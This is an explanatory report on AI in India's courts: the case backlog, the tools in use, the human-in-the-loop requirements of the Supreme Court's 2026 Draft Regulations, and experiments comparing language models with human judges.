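# Human-in-the-loop AI in courts: using AI for efficiency while judges decide

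## Why courts are turning to AI, and what "human in the loop" means

Courts in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe hearings, translate judgments, schedule cases, summarise files and look up earlier decisions. They usually require a human judge to decide the case and answer for the decision. Under this arrangement, commonly called human-in-the-loop, a person must review and verify the software's output and keeps final authority and responsibility. The software's role is assistive, meaning that it supports the judge's work without determining the outcome.

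On 3 June 2026, India's Supreme Court put the condition into writing when it published draft "Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026" (the Draft Regulations), prepared by a committee under Justice P.S. Narasimha. *Order in the Digital Court* (2026), an analysis from Supreme Court Observer, a website that follows the Court, concluded that few courts anywhere had attempted rules this detailed. India is turning to AI because it has far more cases than its judges can hear.

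### India's courts and their backlog

India's Supreme Court is the country's highest court, and its rulings on the law bind every other court. Below it are 25 High Courts, each covering one or more states or territories. They hear appeals and supervise the district courts in their area, where most trials take place. Separate tribunals each decide disputes in a single field; the National Company Law Tribunal, for instance, handles company and insolvency matters. Because the High Courts run the district courts, a rule on AI that the Supreme Court drafts does not automatically govern a trial judge in Kerala.

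India had more than 58 million pending cases in mid-November 2026, according to *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (Mohanty, 2026). (A crore is ten million.) In July, the law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, gave Parliament a total of 56.4 million (Pandey, 2026, *Over 96,000 Cases Pending In Supreme Court*). District and subordinate courts held 49.8 million of these (Thyagarajan, *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*), including 81,275 that were more than 30 years old. The Supreme Court had about 96,000. The remaining 6.5 million or so were in the High Courts, including 80,660 that were more than 30 years old (The New Indian Express, 2026, *More than 96,000 cases pending in SC*). Nearly nine in ten pending cases are in the lower courts, so a tool that works well only in the Supreme Court will do little to reduce the backlog.

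This count probably excludes tribunal cases. The public source for such counts is the National Judicial Data Grid, an online dashboard of pending and decided cases. It has separate pages for the Supreme Court, the High Courts and the district courts, according to an August 2026 government backgrounder reproduced in TaxGuru's *Digital Transformation of Indian Judiciary* (2026). Parliament has only recently passed a bill that provides for a grid covering 16 tribunals and panels, according to Business Standard's *Centre to create national data grid for cases across 16 tribunals, panels* (2026).

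Mohanty reported more than 7,300 vacant posts in the district judiciary and nearly 300 in the High Courts, and put vacancies at nearly 25 per cent of all sanctioned posts. That implies around 30,000 posts and 23,000 sitting judges, or about 2,500 pending cases per judge. This estimate is rough, because the same article's summary line gives a much lower vacancy figure for the lower judiciary, "more than 2,000". A judge with 2,500 cases and 250 working days a year would have to take up ten cases a day to look at each one once a year.

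AI will not fill the empty posts. S.R. Singh, a retired High Court judge whom Mohanty interviewed, called the problem a failure of appointments, because the process of replacing a judge starts only after the judge retires and then takes from one year to nearly three. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) found that the number of judges had risen since 2019, but the number of pending cases had risen faster.

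Official claims about the trend are hard to reconcile with these counts. According to a government factsheet relayed in IANS's *e-Courts Mission Mode Project speeds up disposal of cases* (2026), filings and disposals have both nearly tripled since 2014, with courts "consistently disposing of more cases than are filed each year". That should shrink the backlog, but press counts rose from about 55 million in April 2026 (Pandit and Zaffar, *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern*, 2026) to 56.4 million in July and more than 58 million in November. Perhaps courts are still entering old paper files into the database, which would raise the total without any new filings. The government's account does not explain the discrepancy.

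So the case for AI rests on saving the time of the judges India already has. Sudipto Ghosh, the founder of InLegalLLaMA, a language model for Indian law, told Pandit and Zaffar that much of the time in litigation goes into matching a question to the right statutes and precedents (earlier judgments that a court follows or relies on as authority). Software could do part of that search without changing who decides. But according to the same article, Chief Justice Surya Kant said from the bench that AI was adding work, because court staff now had to verify that the cases in AI-generated citations existed. A research tool shortens the queue of cases only if it saves more time than proper checking takes. The government's usage figures count pages, filings and hearings, so they do not show whether AI saves time overall.

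### The tools, and how far courts use them

Most of this technology reaches the courts through the eCourts Mission Mode Project, a national programme that dates from 2007. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* (Mehta and Nayak, 2026) dates the first phase from 2007 to 2015, while the government counts it from 2011. That phase put computers and networks into more than 14,000 courts. The second phase added electronic filing and the data grid. The third runs from 2023 to 2027 and adds AI.

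The programme's large numbers are for digitisation. By the government's count, courts have scanned 7.53 billion pages of records and held 41.8 million remote hearings, and lawyers and litigants had filed more than 12.5 million cases online by 30 June 2026. The government has earmarked only ₹53.57 crore for AI and other new technology, about 0.7 per cent of the third phase's ₹7,210 crore budget.

*From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a paper from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, describes what most of the AI tools do. Meghwal gave a more recent statement on their status to the lower house of Parliament on 31 July, which IANS reported in *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). Adalat AI was developed outside government by a nonprofit of the same name, which builds AI tools for courts and joined the Silicon Valley start-up programme Y Combinator this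 year, according to Bar and Bench's *Legal-tech nonprofit Adalat AI joins Y Combinator*.

| Tool | What it does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software) | Translates English judgments and orders into Indian languages | In use on a large scale |
| Supreme Court transcription | Turns oral argument into text, chiefly before Constitution Benches (panels of five or more judges on constitutional questions) | In use; official papers differ on whether it is still a pilot |
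| Adalat AI | Transcribes witness statements | Compulsory in Kerala |
| LegRAA (Legal Research Analysis Assistant) | Analyses documents, extracts legal references and organises research for judges | Pilot |
| Digital Courts 2.1 | Shows a judge the whole case file in one window, with voice dictation and translation for drafting orders | Pilot |
| SUPACE (Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency) | Identifies relevant precedents and sets out the facts of a case | Experimental; not in regular judicial use |
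| Filing checker, built with IIT Madras | Flags defects in petitions that lawyers file online | Prototype, open to 200 lawyers |

Indian courts are much further along in using AI for translation and transcription than for legal research. By March 2025, the Supreme Court's translation effort had produced more than 83,000 translated judgments across 18 languages, including 36,344 in Hindi. LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026) reported in October that the Allahabad High Court alone had since made more than 100,000 judgments available in Hindi. According to a Hindi-language explainer in the newspaper Jagran (2026), the Kerala High Court has made Adalat AI mandatory for recording witness statements throughout the state. The research assistants, which come closest to a judge's reasoning, are still being tested.

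It is not always clear, though, whether a tool is being piloted or in routine use. In February the Press Information Bureau presented Supreme Court transcription as a success that was spreading from Constitution Benches to ordinary hearing days, but the August backgrounder listed transcription and translation among initiatives "under pilot testing". Supreme Court Observer counted SUPACE among the tools the Court had already used, while the government called it experimental. Neither government paper gives an error rate for any tool, so the counts of translated judgments show volume but not accuracy.

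Judges also use AI tools that their courts have not provided. Pandit and Zaffar recount that in March 2023 a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court paused a murder suspect's bail hearing to ask ChatGPT about the law on bail where an assault involved cruelty. The judge refused bail and disclosed the query in the written order, which is the only reason anyone knows about it. A table of official pilots will therefore understate how much judges already use AI.

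### How a language model answers a legal question

These research assistants usually combine a search engine with a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue a passage plausibly. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a trial judge asks whether an accused man must get bail because the police filed their charge sheet on the 91st day. Indian law gives a right to bail when investigators miss a deadline of 60 or 90 days, depending on the offence. A typical system works through the question in four steps.

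1. In advance, it cuts its library of judgments and statutes into short passages and converts each into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists.
2. It converts the judge's question in the same way and picks out the passages whose numbers lie closest.
3. It places those passages, together with the question, in front of the language model.
4. The model writes an answer one small piece at a time. Each piece, or token, is a word or part of a word.

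In the last step the model is working with a probability:

P(next token | question, retrieved passages, answer so far)

The model computes this for every token in its vocabulary, picks a likely one, adds it to the answer and repeats. Training usually makes true continuations more likely than false ones, and having the right passage in the input helps a great deal. But no term in that expression represents whether a case exists or is still good law.

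The search can introduce errors because similar wording is a poor guide to legal authority. A judgment on late charge sheets will often set out the prosecution's argument at length before rejecting it, and that argument may resemble the judge's question more closely than the ruling does. An overruled judgment is also worded much like the one that overruled it. India replaced its code of criminal procedure in 2024, so the passages that match best may cite section numbers from the old code.

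Errors can also enter when the model writes its answer. The model may have the correct passage but drop a condition from it, or present one judge's dissent as the court's decision. If the search found nothing useful, the model can still write a fluent answer from patterns in its training. Legal citations have a regular form (two party names, a year, a law report, a page number), so a model trained on millions of them can easily produce a new one, and a research note can end up citing a precedent that no court ever decided. Better search makes this less frequent. Ghosh's model retrieves Indian case law, but he still warned Pandit and Zaffar that it can produce confident but incorrect answers if nobody verifies them.

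The usual word for such output is hallucination. The Draft Regulations that the Supreme Court of India published with its notice, *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), define the term more broadly than everyday usage does. Their definition covers output that looks plausible but is false, fabricated, misleading or without a verifiable source, and it expressly includes the "misstatement, or erroneous representation" of precedents and statutes. A wrong description of a real case is therefore also a hallucination. This matters for checking because a search for the case name will expose an invented judgment but not a misdescribed one.

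### What counts as a human in the loop

Regulation 3 of the Draft Regulations defines human-in-the-loop as a process in which AI outputs are "subject to mandatory human review, supervision and verification". Under this definition, a human always makes the final decision and is responsible for it.

When a person only monitors a running system, engineers call the arrangement human-on-the-loop. For example, software might publish the next day's list of hearings every evening, and the list takes effect unless a registrar stops it. This does not count as human-in-the-loop, which would require the registrar to check and approve the list before it took effect. Monitoring takes less work, and it may be adequate where mistakes are easy to spot and undo.

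A judge who signs an AI-drafted order without reading it does not meet the definition either. The judge had the authority to refuse and will be blamed if the order is wrong, but did not review it. This case is harder to detect because the signed order looks the same whether the judge spent an hour or ten seconds on it, so a signature alone is weak evidence of review.

The draft's working rule on verification is looser than its definition. Regulation 8(3) requires officers to treat AI output as advisory and take "reasonable care" to verify it before use, with two exceptions. The responsible officer may skip verification for reasons recorded in writing, and purely administrative tools count as verified, with no check of each output, once the court's AI Secretariat has certified them as reliable. Supreme Court Observer also complained that the draft gives little guidance on what reasonable care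 involves.

How much the exceptions matter depends on the type of work. The draft separates adjudicatory functions, which apply law to facts to settle someone's rights or liabilities (recording evidence, framing the issues, giving judgment), from administrative functions such as filing, listing, issuing notices and keeping records. Human-in-the-loop is mandatory for adjudication and sentencing, and for applications that carry higher risk to liberty, legal rights or the integrity of outcomes. For a certified administrative tool, the class exception comes close to human-on-the-loop in practice. That seems reasonable for calculating court fees, but less clearly so for deciding the order of hearings, which the draft also classes as administrative, because the timing of a hearing matters a great deal to a prisoner awaiting trial. The written waiver is the more troubling exception because regulation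 8(3) does not confine it to administrative work, and it is hard to reconcile with a definition that makes verification mandatory.

Under Regulation 40, the officer who supervises an AI system keeps full discretion to accept, modify or reject its output. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is an override. The right to override is of little use if the officer never notices a reason to do so.

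Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a judge to act on a wrong answer or to miss a problem the software did not flag. If a research tool has been right the last two hundred times, even a diligent judge may think it sensible to skip the next check, particularly with 2,500 cases to handle. Improving the tool can make this worse, because people get less practice at catching errors as errors become rarer. The Draft Regulations define hallucination but not automation bias. The training they prescribe for judges and staff must address "AI bias, hallucinations and technical errors", all of which are faults in the software.

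Pressure from the backlog appears to be leading some judges to propose going well beyond assistive use. On 21 November 2026 Justice Joymalya Bagchi of the Supreme Court proposed round-the-clock AI courts for divorces by mutual consent. Roy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts* that Bagchi would also transfer routine judicial work, such as requests for an early hearing and procedural directions, to AI systems so that judges could concentrate on substantive disputes. Such a court could still fit the definition of human in the loop if a judge reviewed every divorce decree before it took effect. Without that review, it would violate the draft's ban on judicial outcomes that software reaches alone.

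### The rules so far

India's High Courts moved before its Supreme Court did.

- **July 2025:** The Kerala High Court issued a policy on AI for the district courts under its supervision.
- **November 2025:** The Supreme Court published a white paper on AI and the judiciary.
- **5 December 2025:** Meghwal told Parliament that there was still no formal policy or set of guidelines for AI in judicial processes, and that the tools remained in controlled pilots, according to The Morung Express' *No formal policy for adopting AI tools in judicial processes yet*.
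- **3 June 2026:** The Supreme Court published the Draft Regulations and invited comments until 20 June.
- **16 June 2026:** It extended the deadline to 15 July, citing the response so far and requests for more time.

The Gujarat High Court has also adopted its own AI policy. Jagran still described the national rules as a draft on 24 November 2026, and there had been no reports of any court bringing them into force.

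Even a final text would not take effect everywhere at once. Under regulation 1(2) of the Draft Regulations, the Chief Justice of India sets the starting date for the Supreme Court, and the Chief Justice of each High Court sets it for that court and for the courts and tribunals within its jurisdiction. Different provisions may start on different dates. The text is meant to apply to every court in the country, but eleven days after its publication, *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts?* (Dave, 2026) examined whether it can apply to the High Courts at all. Leaving the date to each Chief Justice avoids a direct clash over that question, but a High Court could delay indefinitely, and two trial judges in neighbouring states could have different duties to check the same tool.

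The Draft Regulations currently bind nobody. A judge in Kerala must follow the Kerala policy, while a judge in a state without a policy has only the general law on how to reach and justify a decision. The Supreme Court added to that law in July 2026 with a ruling on orders that rest on invented precedents, and this ruling applies nationwide.

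## Why the decision is kept with a human judge

The July ruling, the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), set aside an insolvency order built on invented precedents. The Court asserted "total and absolute control over adjudication" and called for a human in the loop throughout. Chief Justice Surya Kant said in August that AI cannot replace "judicial conscience" (The New Indian Express, *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience*, 2026). *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?* (Browning, 2025) starts from US Chief Justice John Roberts's 2023 warning that AI risked "dehumanizing the law".

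These phrases mix several arguments. Some would rule out a machine judge no matter how well it performed, while others depend on how well it performs.

### Legal authority and the right to a hearing

The simplest argument is that the law gives only judges the power to decide cases. Under India's Constitution, the President appoints the judges of the Supreme Court and the High Courts, and state governors appoint district judges. A court order binds people because someone who holds one of these offices made it. A program holds no such office, so its output is not legally binding.

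This settles the matter for now, but it is not a reason to keep the law as it is. Parliament sometimes creates new decision-makers, such as the National Company Law Tribunal, but a machine judge would probably be harder to create. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a constitutional amendment on judicial appointments because it damaged judicial independence, which the Court treats as part of the Constitution's unamendable core. Software that the government buys and configures would invite the same objection.

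Arbitration differs from court because an arbitrator's power comes mainly from the parties' agreement. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner, a law professor there, pointed to AI arbitration platforms that promise faster and much cheaper decisions. The American Arbitration Association has developed one. AI judging may well catch on in arbitration first.

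The right to a hearing also requires that whoever decides a case has heard it. In *Gullapalli Nageswara Rao* (1959), India's Supreme Court considered a plan to nationalise bus routes. A department secretary had heard the objectors, and the chief minister had then decided. The Court rejected this procedure because a hearing means little if someone else makes the decision.

The rule that whoever decides a case must hear the parties limits AI assistance as well as AI judges. A judge who decides from a two-page AI summary of a 400-page file has arguably not heard them. The US Supreme Court set a workable standard in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), holding that subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence but the officer who decides must still consider it.

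Whether a model could satisfy the rule by itself depends on what a hearing is for. If the purpose is to make sure the decision-maker takes in everything the parties submitted, a model might do better than a judge with ten files to open in a day. But if a hearing also exists to let people try to persuade another human being, a model alone would not be enough, however much it read.

### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

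Judges must give reasons, and those reasons are supposed to be the ones that produced the decision. D.Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, said in November that both the decision and its reasons "must belong to the judge", according to IANS's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026). As Posner objected in the lecture, nothing guarantees that the reasons a language model states are the ones that produced its verdict.

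In experiments described below, Posner and Shivam Saran told OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide an appeal as a formalist, who sticks to the legal rules, and then as a realist, who also weighs consequences. It upheld the conviction every time and gave reasons to match.

The reasons human judges give are not always what led to their decisions either. When 31 US federal judges decided the same appeal, sympathy for the defendant influenced the results, yet no judge mentioned it. Three wrote reasons that supported the opposite outcome to the one they had entered. So the argument from reasons distinguishes people from machines less clearly than it first appears to. It is stronger against judges asking a model to justify an outcome they have already chosen. Those reasons certainly did not produce the decision, and the appeal court will be reviewing an argument that nobody relied on.

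Chandrachud also said, correctly, that appeals cannot hold a language model to account. Appeals mostly test decisions, and a higher court could overturn a program's order as easily as a judge's. But a program has nothing to lose, whereas a careless district judge risks criticism from the High Court, a stalled career or dismissal.

Someone else could bear those consequences. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India described Garfield Law, an AI-driven law firm that the solicitors' regulator for England and Wales authorised in 2025. The firm's system needs the client's approval for every step and cannot propose case law. Named solicitors answer for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. A government could likewise name an official to answer for a machine judge. But that official would answer for thousands of decisions the machine had made, and would have little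 to tell a litigant who asked why she lost. The arrangement could compensate her for a mistake, but no person would have weighed her case.

### The Supreme Court's worry about lost skill

*Pooja Ramesh Singh* gives the most space to AI's effect on judges. The Supreme Court of India wrote that courts absorbed earlier technologies without trouble, but that AI offers an alternative to "our own thinking, reasoning and even decision making". In the Court's view, people find comfort in delegating, and if they make a habit of delegating their thinking, they lose the ability to tell right from wrong and truth from falsehood, because nobody is born with that ability and only practice maintains it. The Court calls this practice *saadhana*, an Indian term for sustained, disciplined effort, often spiritual. It wants lawyers and judges to stay "two steps ahead" of the technology and choose deliberately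 when to use it, and it accepts that this will take regulations as well as rulings.

The Court cited no evidence that judges have lost skill in this way. The claim is plausible, but the loss surely depends on which tasks judges stop doing. Judges who stop reading precedents or writing first drafts lose practice at judging. They would lose little that matters to judging if they stopped taking notes by hand, and Chandrachud complains that Indian judges already spend too much time on such work.

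This argument also raises a problem for human-in-the-loop rules, which let judges use AI every day but rely on them to catch its mistakes. If the Court is right about habit, judges will become less likely to catch those mistakes the more they use AI, and this will happen sooner with a more reliable tool.

### Experiments in which a model followed the law more closely

However, there is now some evidence that language models apply the law more faithfully than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a task that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had set for the 31 federal judges and for 91 law students.

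Each participant sat as an appeal judge in a war crimes case, adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things:

- **The precedent.** Some participants received an earlier ruling that supported the conviction, and others received one that pointed to reversal.
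- **The defendant.** He was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. In their view of the law, only the precedent should have mattered.

The contrast was sharpest when the precedent supported the conviction. GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs with the sympathetic defendant and in 24 of 25 with the unsympathetic one. The judges upheld it 40% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and every time for the unsympathetic one. The students behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

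These percentages are based on very few judges, and the precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. GPT-4o also followed precedent less closely than this comparison suggests. It still upheld roughly three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent pointed to reversal, perhaps because most appeals in its training text fail. The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o, so Posner and Saran had it write a summary and decide from that, a practice the hearing rule should make us wary of in a judge.

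In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested newer models on a more ordinary dispute, using an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the experiment's case, a woman is seriously injured while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such awards at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

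Wyoming courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges, who had 50 minutes each, gave it 52% of the time.

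| Court | Place of accident | Shared home state | Expected law | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 |

The judges applied the expected law in 23 of 33 cases where it gave the woman full compensation, but in only 9 of 28 where it capped her award. They seem to have disliked the cap, although the numbers are too small to be sure. Most of the departures also came under South Dakota's standard, which Posner and Saran think may allow a judge to choose the other state's law. Under Wyoming's firm rule, 10 of 13 judges followed the law.

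Of the 26 South Dakota decisions that departed from the expected answer, 14 contained a plain legal mistake, which discretion does not excuse. In each, the judge looked at where the parties lived after the accident instead of where they lived when it happened.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Other models scored between 92% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 50% (GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout), so the result depends heavily on the model.

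AI has done badly on some other tests. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber averaged 72% on factual correctness and under 40% on legal reasoning. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) used 138 insurance scenarios and found that models' readings of legal language were unstable when the researchers varied the question. GPT-5's score suggests that newer models have overcome some of these weaknesses. But the car accident case supplied settled facts, both sides' arguments and the full text of every authority they cited. A trial judge often has to work out which witness to believe before any of that is available.

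### Delay and inconsistency

Even a flawed machine judge might be better than waiting. In *Hussainara Khatoon* (1979), which concerned prisoners in Bihar who had been jailed awaiting trial for longer than their maximum possible sentences, India's Supreme Court held that a speedy trial is part of the constitutional right to life and liberty. For some litigants whose cases have been pending for more than 30 years, the realistic alternative to a machine's decision is no decision in their lifetime, so a human judge's ability to listen better is of little comfort to them.

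How much time would AI decisions save, though, if judges stayed involved? Suppose that reviewing an AI decision takes a fraction *c* of the time a judge needs to decide the case afresh, and that a fraction *r* of cases then go to a full rehearing. Judicial time per case becomes:

new time = (*c* + *r*) × old time

If reviewing a case takes half as long as deciding it and 30% of cases need a rehearing, the court saves only a fifth of its judges' time. It could save far more by cutting review time to almost nothing, but judges would then be signing decisions they had barely checked.

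Human judges are also inconsistent. In both experiments they reached different results on identical facts, so the outcome of a real case presumably depends in part on which judge hears it. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined bail decisions in New York, where the law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will flee. The researchers estimated that replacing judges with a predictive model could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

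Models are inconsistent too. When Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 GPT-4o runs with the same settings, 24 gave a different result. If a model were perfectly consistent, every court that used it would repeat its mistakes, whereas a judge's mistakes affect only that judge's cases.

### Whether following the rule is good judging

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge. They argue that it decided like the law students, and that nobody thinks students would make better judges than experienced professionals. This argument seems hasty, because students might be worse at running a trial or assessing a witness and still be as good as judges, or better, at applying a precedent to agreed facts, which was the only task in the experiment.

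A better reply is that law develops partly because judges resist results they find unjust. Many of the human judges in Klerman and Spamann's 2017–2018 experiment balked at applying Kansas's damages cap, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down as unconstitutional. GPT-5 applied it without exception. If courts applied every rule without resistance, they would have fewer ways to discover which rules are bad.

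Resistance to a rule is only useful in this way when it is open. The two Wyoming judges who refused to apply the cap invoked a public policy exception, which an appeal court could examine and reject. The judges who went easier on a sympathetic war crimes defendant gave no sign of it in their reasons, so nobody could review it. A decision-maker that simply follows the rule looks rather attractive compared with one that acts on a hidden preference.

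### What greater accuracy would change

Even if a model decided every case as well as the best judges do, it would hold no judicial office, so under the argument from legal authority it could not decide cases until the law changed. It also could not decide them if the parties' right to a hearing means a hearing before a person. If that right is only to full consideration of what the parties submitted, the objection based on it weakens as models get better at reading long files.

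Greater accuracy alone would not answer the objection that an AI may not give its real reasons, because a model could reach the right result for reasons it does not state. That objection will weaken only if researchers can show that the stated reasons drive the decisions. If AI made fewer mistakes, the question of responsibility would come up less often, but the victim of a rare mistake would still need someone to answer for it. Only the worry that judges will lose skill grows as AI improves.

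It would also be hard to know that a model had become this accurate, because contested cases have no agreed answers to check its decisions against. Posner and Saran point out that researchers usually evaluate language models by how well they reproduce human work, a method that cannot show that a model has surpassed humans. They can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes that turn on the mechanical application of rules, with human judges reviewing the results. An undisputed divorce might qualify, but a contested bail application would not.

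### Whether people find AI judging fair

Courts also depend on people accepting their decisions, including the people who lose. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether an AI judge would undermine that acceptance. According to the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023), the scenarios involved a shop that refuses a refund for a damaged camera, a defendant who is denied bail, and another who receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The study varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to understand.

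Chen and colleagues report that participants generally saw human proceedings as fairer than AI ones. But a hearing before the AI judge helped to narrow the gap, and in some circumstances participants rated the AI court as no less fair than the human one. Part of what people value in a hearing seems to be the chance to speak, even to an AI judge.

Judges appear to lose very little public approval when they use AI assistance. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) asked 1,800 Americans to read about a judge who set bail or passed sentence, then give ratings from 1 to 5.

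| How the judge decided | Legitimacy | Procedural fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Own expertise only | 3.32 | 3.44 |
| Expertise and an AI tool | 3.24 | 3.35 |
| AI tool only | 3.14 | 3.21 |

Adding an AI tool lowered both scores by a small but statistically significant amount, less than a tenth of a point. The gap was larger in the words participants chose to describe what they had read, which were much less favourable to the judge who relied on AI alone.

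Fine and colleagues also found that Black participants gave judges higher legitimacy ratings overall, but the effect of AI on those ratings did not differ significantly by race. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' suggestion that Black participants were more open to AI-assisted judging. A 2024 study by Kim and Peng, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), gives that suggestion better support. It found a general aversion to AI judging in the United States, but more approval among racial and ethnic minorities.

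Attitudes also depend on what people think the AI is like. In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, respondents found an AI judge more acceptable if it always gave the same output for the same input, and also if it could understand the feelings of the people involved. People don't always prefer human decisions. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters.

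Neither Chen and colleagues nor Fine and colleagues asked participants to choose between a decision by software this month and one by a judge in ten years. For many people with cases in India's district courts, that question may be more relevant than the ones the studies asked.

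## Which court tasks AI may do

Litigants would not get that choice under the Draft Regulations, because a human judge must decide every case. The Draft Regulations divide the rest of a court's work into tasks AI may do if a person checks the result and a few uses that are banned even with human checking. Tasks such as summarising a file are hard to classify, because a summary doesn't decide the case but can determine what the judge knows when deciding it.

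### Adjudicatory and administrative work

Regulation 3 distinguishes adjudicatory from administrative functions by whether the work "directly involves the application of law to facts". Software that condenses the police file into two pages does not apply law to facts directly, as a judge does when refusing bail, so on a literal reading summarising is administrative work, like calculating court fees. The AI Secretariat could then certify a summarising tool once, and nobody would have to compare its summaries with the files. However, the definition also covers the "hearing and disposal" of applications, and preparing the file is arguably part of hearing the case.

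AI may also be used in some adjudicatory tasks. The draft permits automated transcription, for example, even though recording evidence is expressly adjudicatory. Onmanorama's *All trial courts in Kerala to use AI tool for witness depositions* (2025) reports that Kerala's trial courts must use Adalat AI for depositions from 1 November 2025, following a pilot in a few Ernakulam courts. A court with technical problems must seek approval before using another tool.

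Two general principles apply to both kinds of work. Regulation 4, on human primacy, makes AI "strictly subservient" to human judgment, confines it to an assistive role and reserves questions of law, fact and justice for judicial officers. Regulation 12, on proportionality, ties safeguards to risk. It requires a human in the loop for higher-risk uses and adds independent oversight. The human-in-the-loop requirement would probably cover a summary in a bail case even if summarising counts as administrative, but only if someone in the court recognises the risk.

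### Permitted tasks and their checks

Regulation 19 lists eleven kinds of permitted use. Each needs prior written approval from the Appropriate Authority, which is either a new national body at the Supreme Court or a committee of judges in each High Court. Officers nominated by the authority must then supervise the tool and verify its output. The authority may also approve uses outside the list if it records its reasons.

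The table lists the main tasks in the draft that the Supreme Court of India published, with the checks in regulations 8, 19 and 20.

| Task | Human check |
|---|---|
| Transcribing hearings | A designated officer reviews the transcript and certifies its accuracy |
| Translating judgments, pleadings and other documents | A person verifies accuracy and fidelity to the original |
| Detecting fraud or forged documents in administrative work | A person reviews every output before anyone acts on it |
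| Legal research, finding precedents, checking citations, summarising documents | General duty only: supervision and reasonable care to verify |
| Scheduling, listing, ordering the docket, spotting defects in filings | General duty, or one certification for the whole tool |
| Generating notices, summons and standard forms | General duty, or one certification for the whole tool |
| Answering litigants' questions by chatbot | A person oversees how the chatbot functions |
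| Advising on adjudication or sentencing | Mandatory human in the loop, with independent evaluation by the judge |
| Risk scoring, or predicting how a party or witness will behave | None suffices; the use is unlawful |

The draft requires a stricter check for a translated pleading than for a summarised one. This is odd, because research and summaries come closest to the judge's reasoning. The draft attaches no specific check to either, and the responsible officer can waive even the general duty by recording reasons. Perhaps the drafters assumed that the judge would read the file anyway. If so, they should have made that a condition, because a judge who reads the whole file gains much less from the summary.

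The permitted list also omits drafting orders. A tool for that would need separate approval, but the drafters evidently expect similar tools, since a committee must develop and deploy tools "to assist in adjudication" under regulation 26.

### How much influence "alone or solely" leaves

Regulation 20 contains nine prohibitions, which it calls "absolute and non-derogable". A Chief Justice may relax other parts of the rules but not these. Five of the nine are nevertheless conditional. For example, a court may not train AI on personal data unless the Appropriate Authority approves.

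Two of the conditional bans concern judging. Regulation 20(1)(b) forbids reaching any judicial outcome through algorithmic decision-making "alone or solely" on the basis of AI-generated material. This is much narrower than the strict ban on using AI to reach judgments that The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) described. A judge who reads an AI-written order, agrees with it and signs it has not relied on the algorithm alone.

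The drafters defined algorithmic decision-making broadly enough to include using an output to "inform" a decision. A ban on everything in that definition would have covered most research tools. But adding the word "alone" narrowed the ban so much that it now covers little beyond cases in which no human contributed anything.

Two other phrases in the same clause could make it stricter, though. The clause makes the human judge the "determinative authority", and a judge who adopts an order without reading it arguably doesn't fit that description. It also covers "any judgment, order, or finding of fact or law", so the ban applies to each finding as well as to the final result. If a judge finds that the accused has two earlier convictions from an AI summary, without opening the record, that finding rests solely on AI-generated information, even if the judge thought hard about everything else.

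This seems the better reading. It gives effect to the words "finding of fact" and would stop an officer from using the written waiver to avoid checking a fact that matters. But it would be hard to enforce, because an order does not normally show whether the judge got a fact from the file or from the summary.

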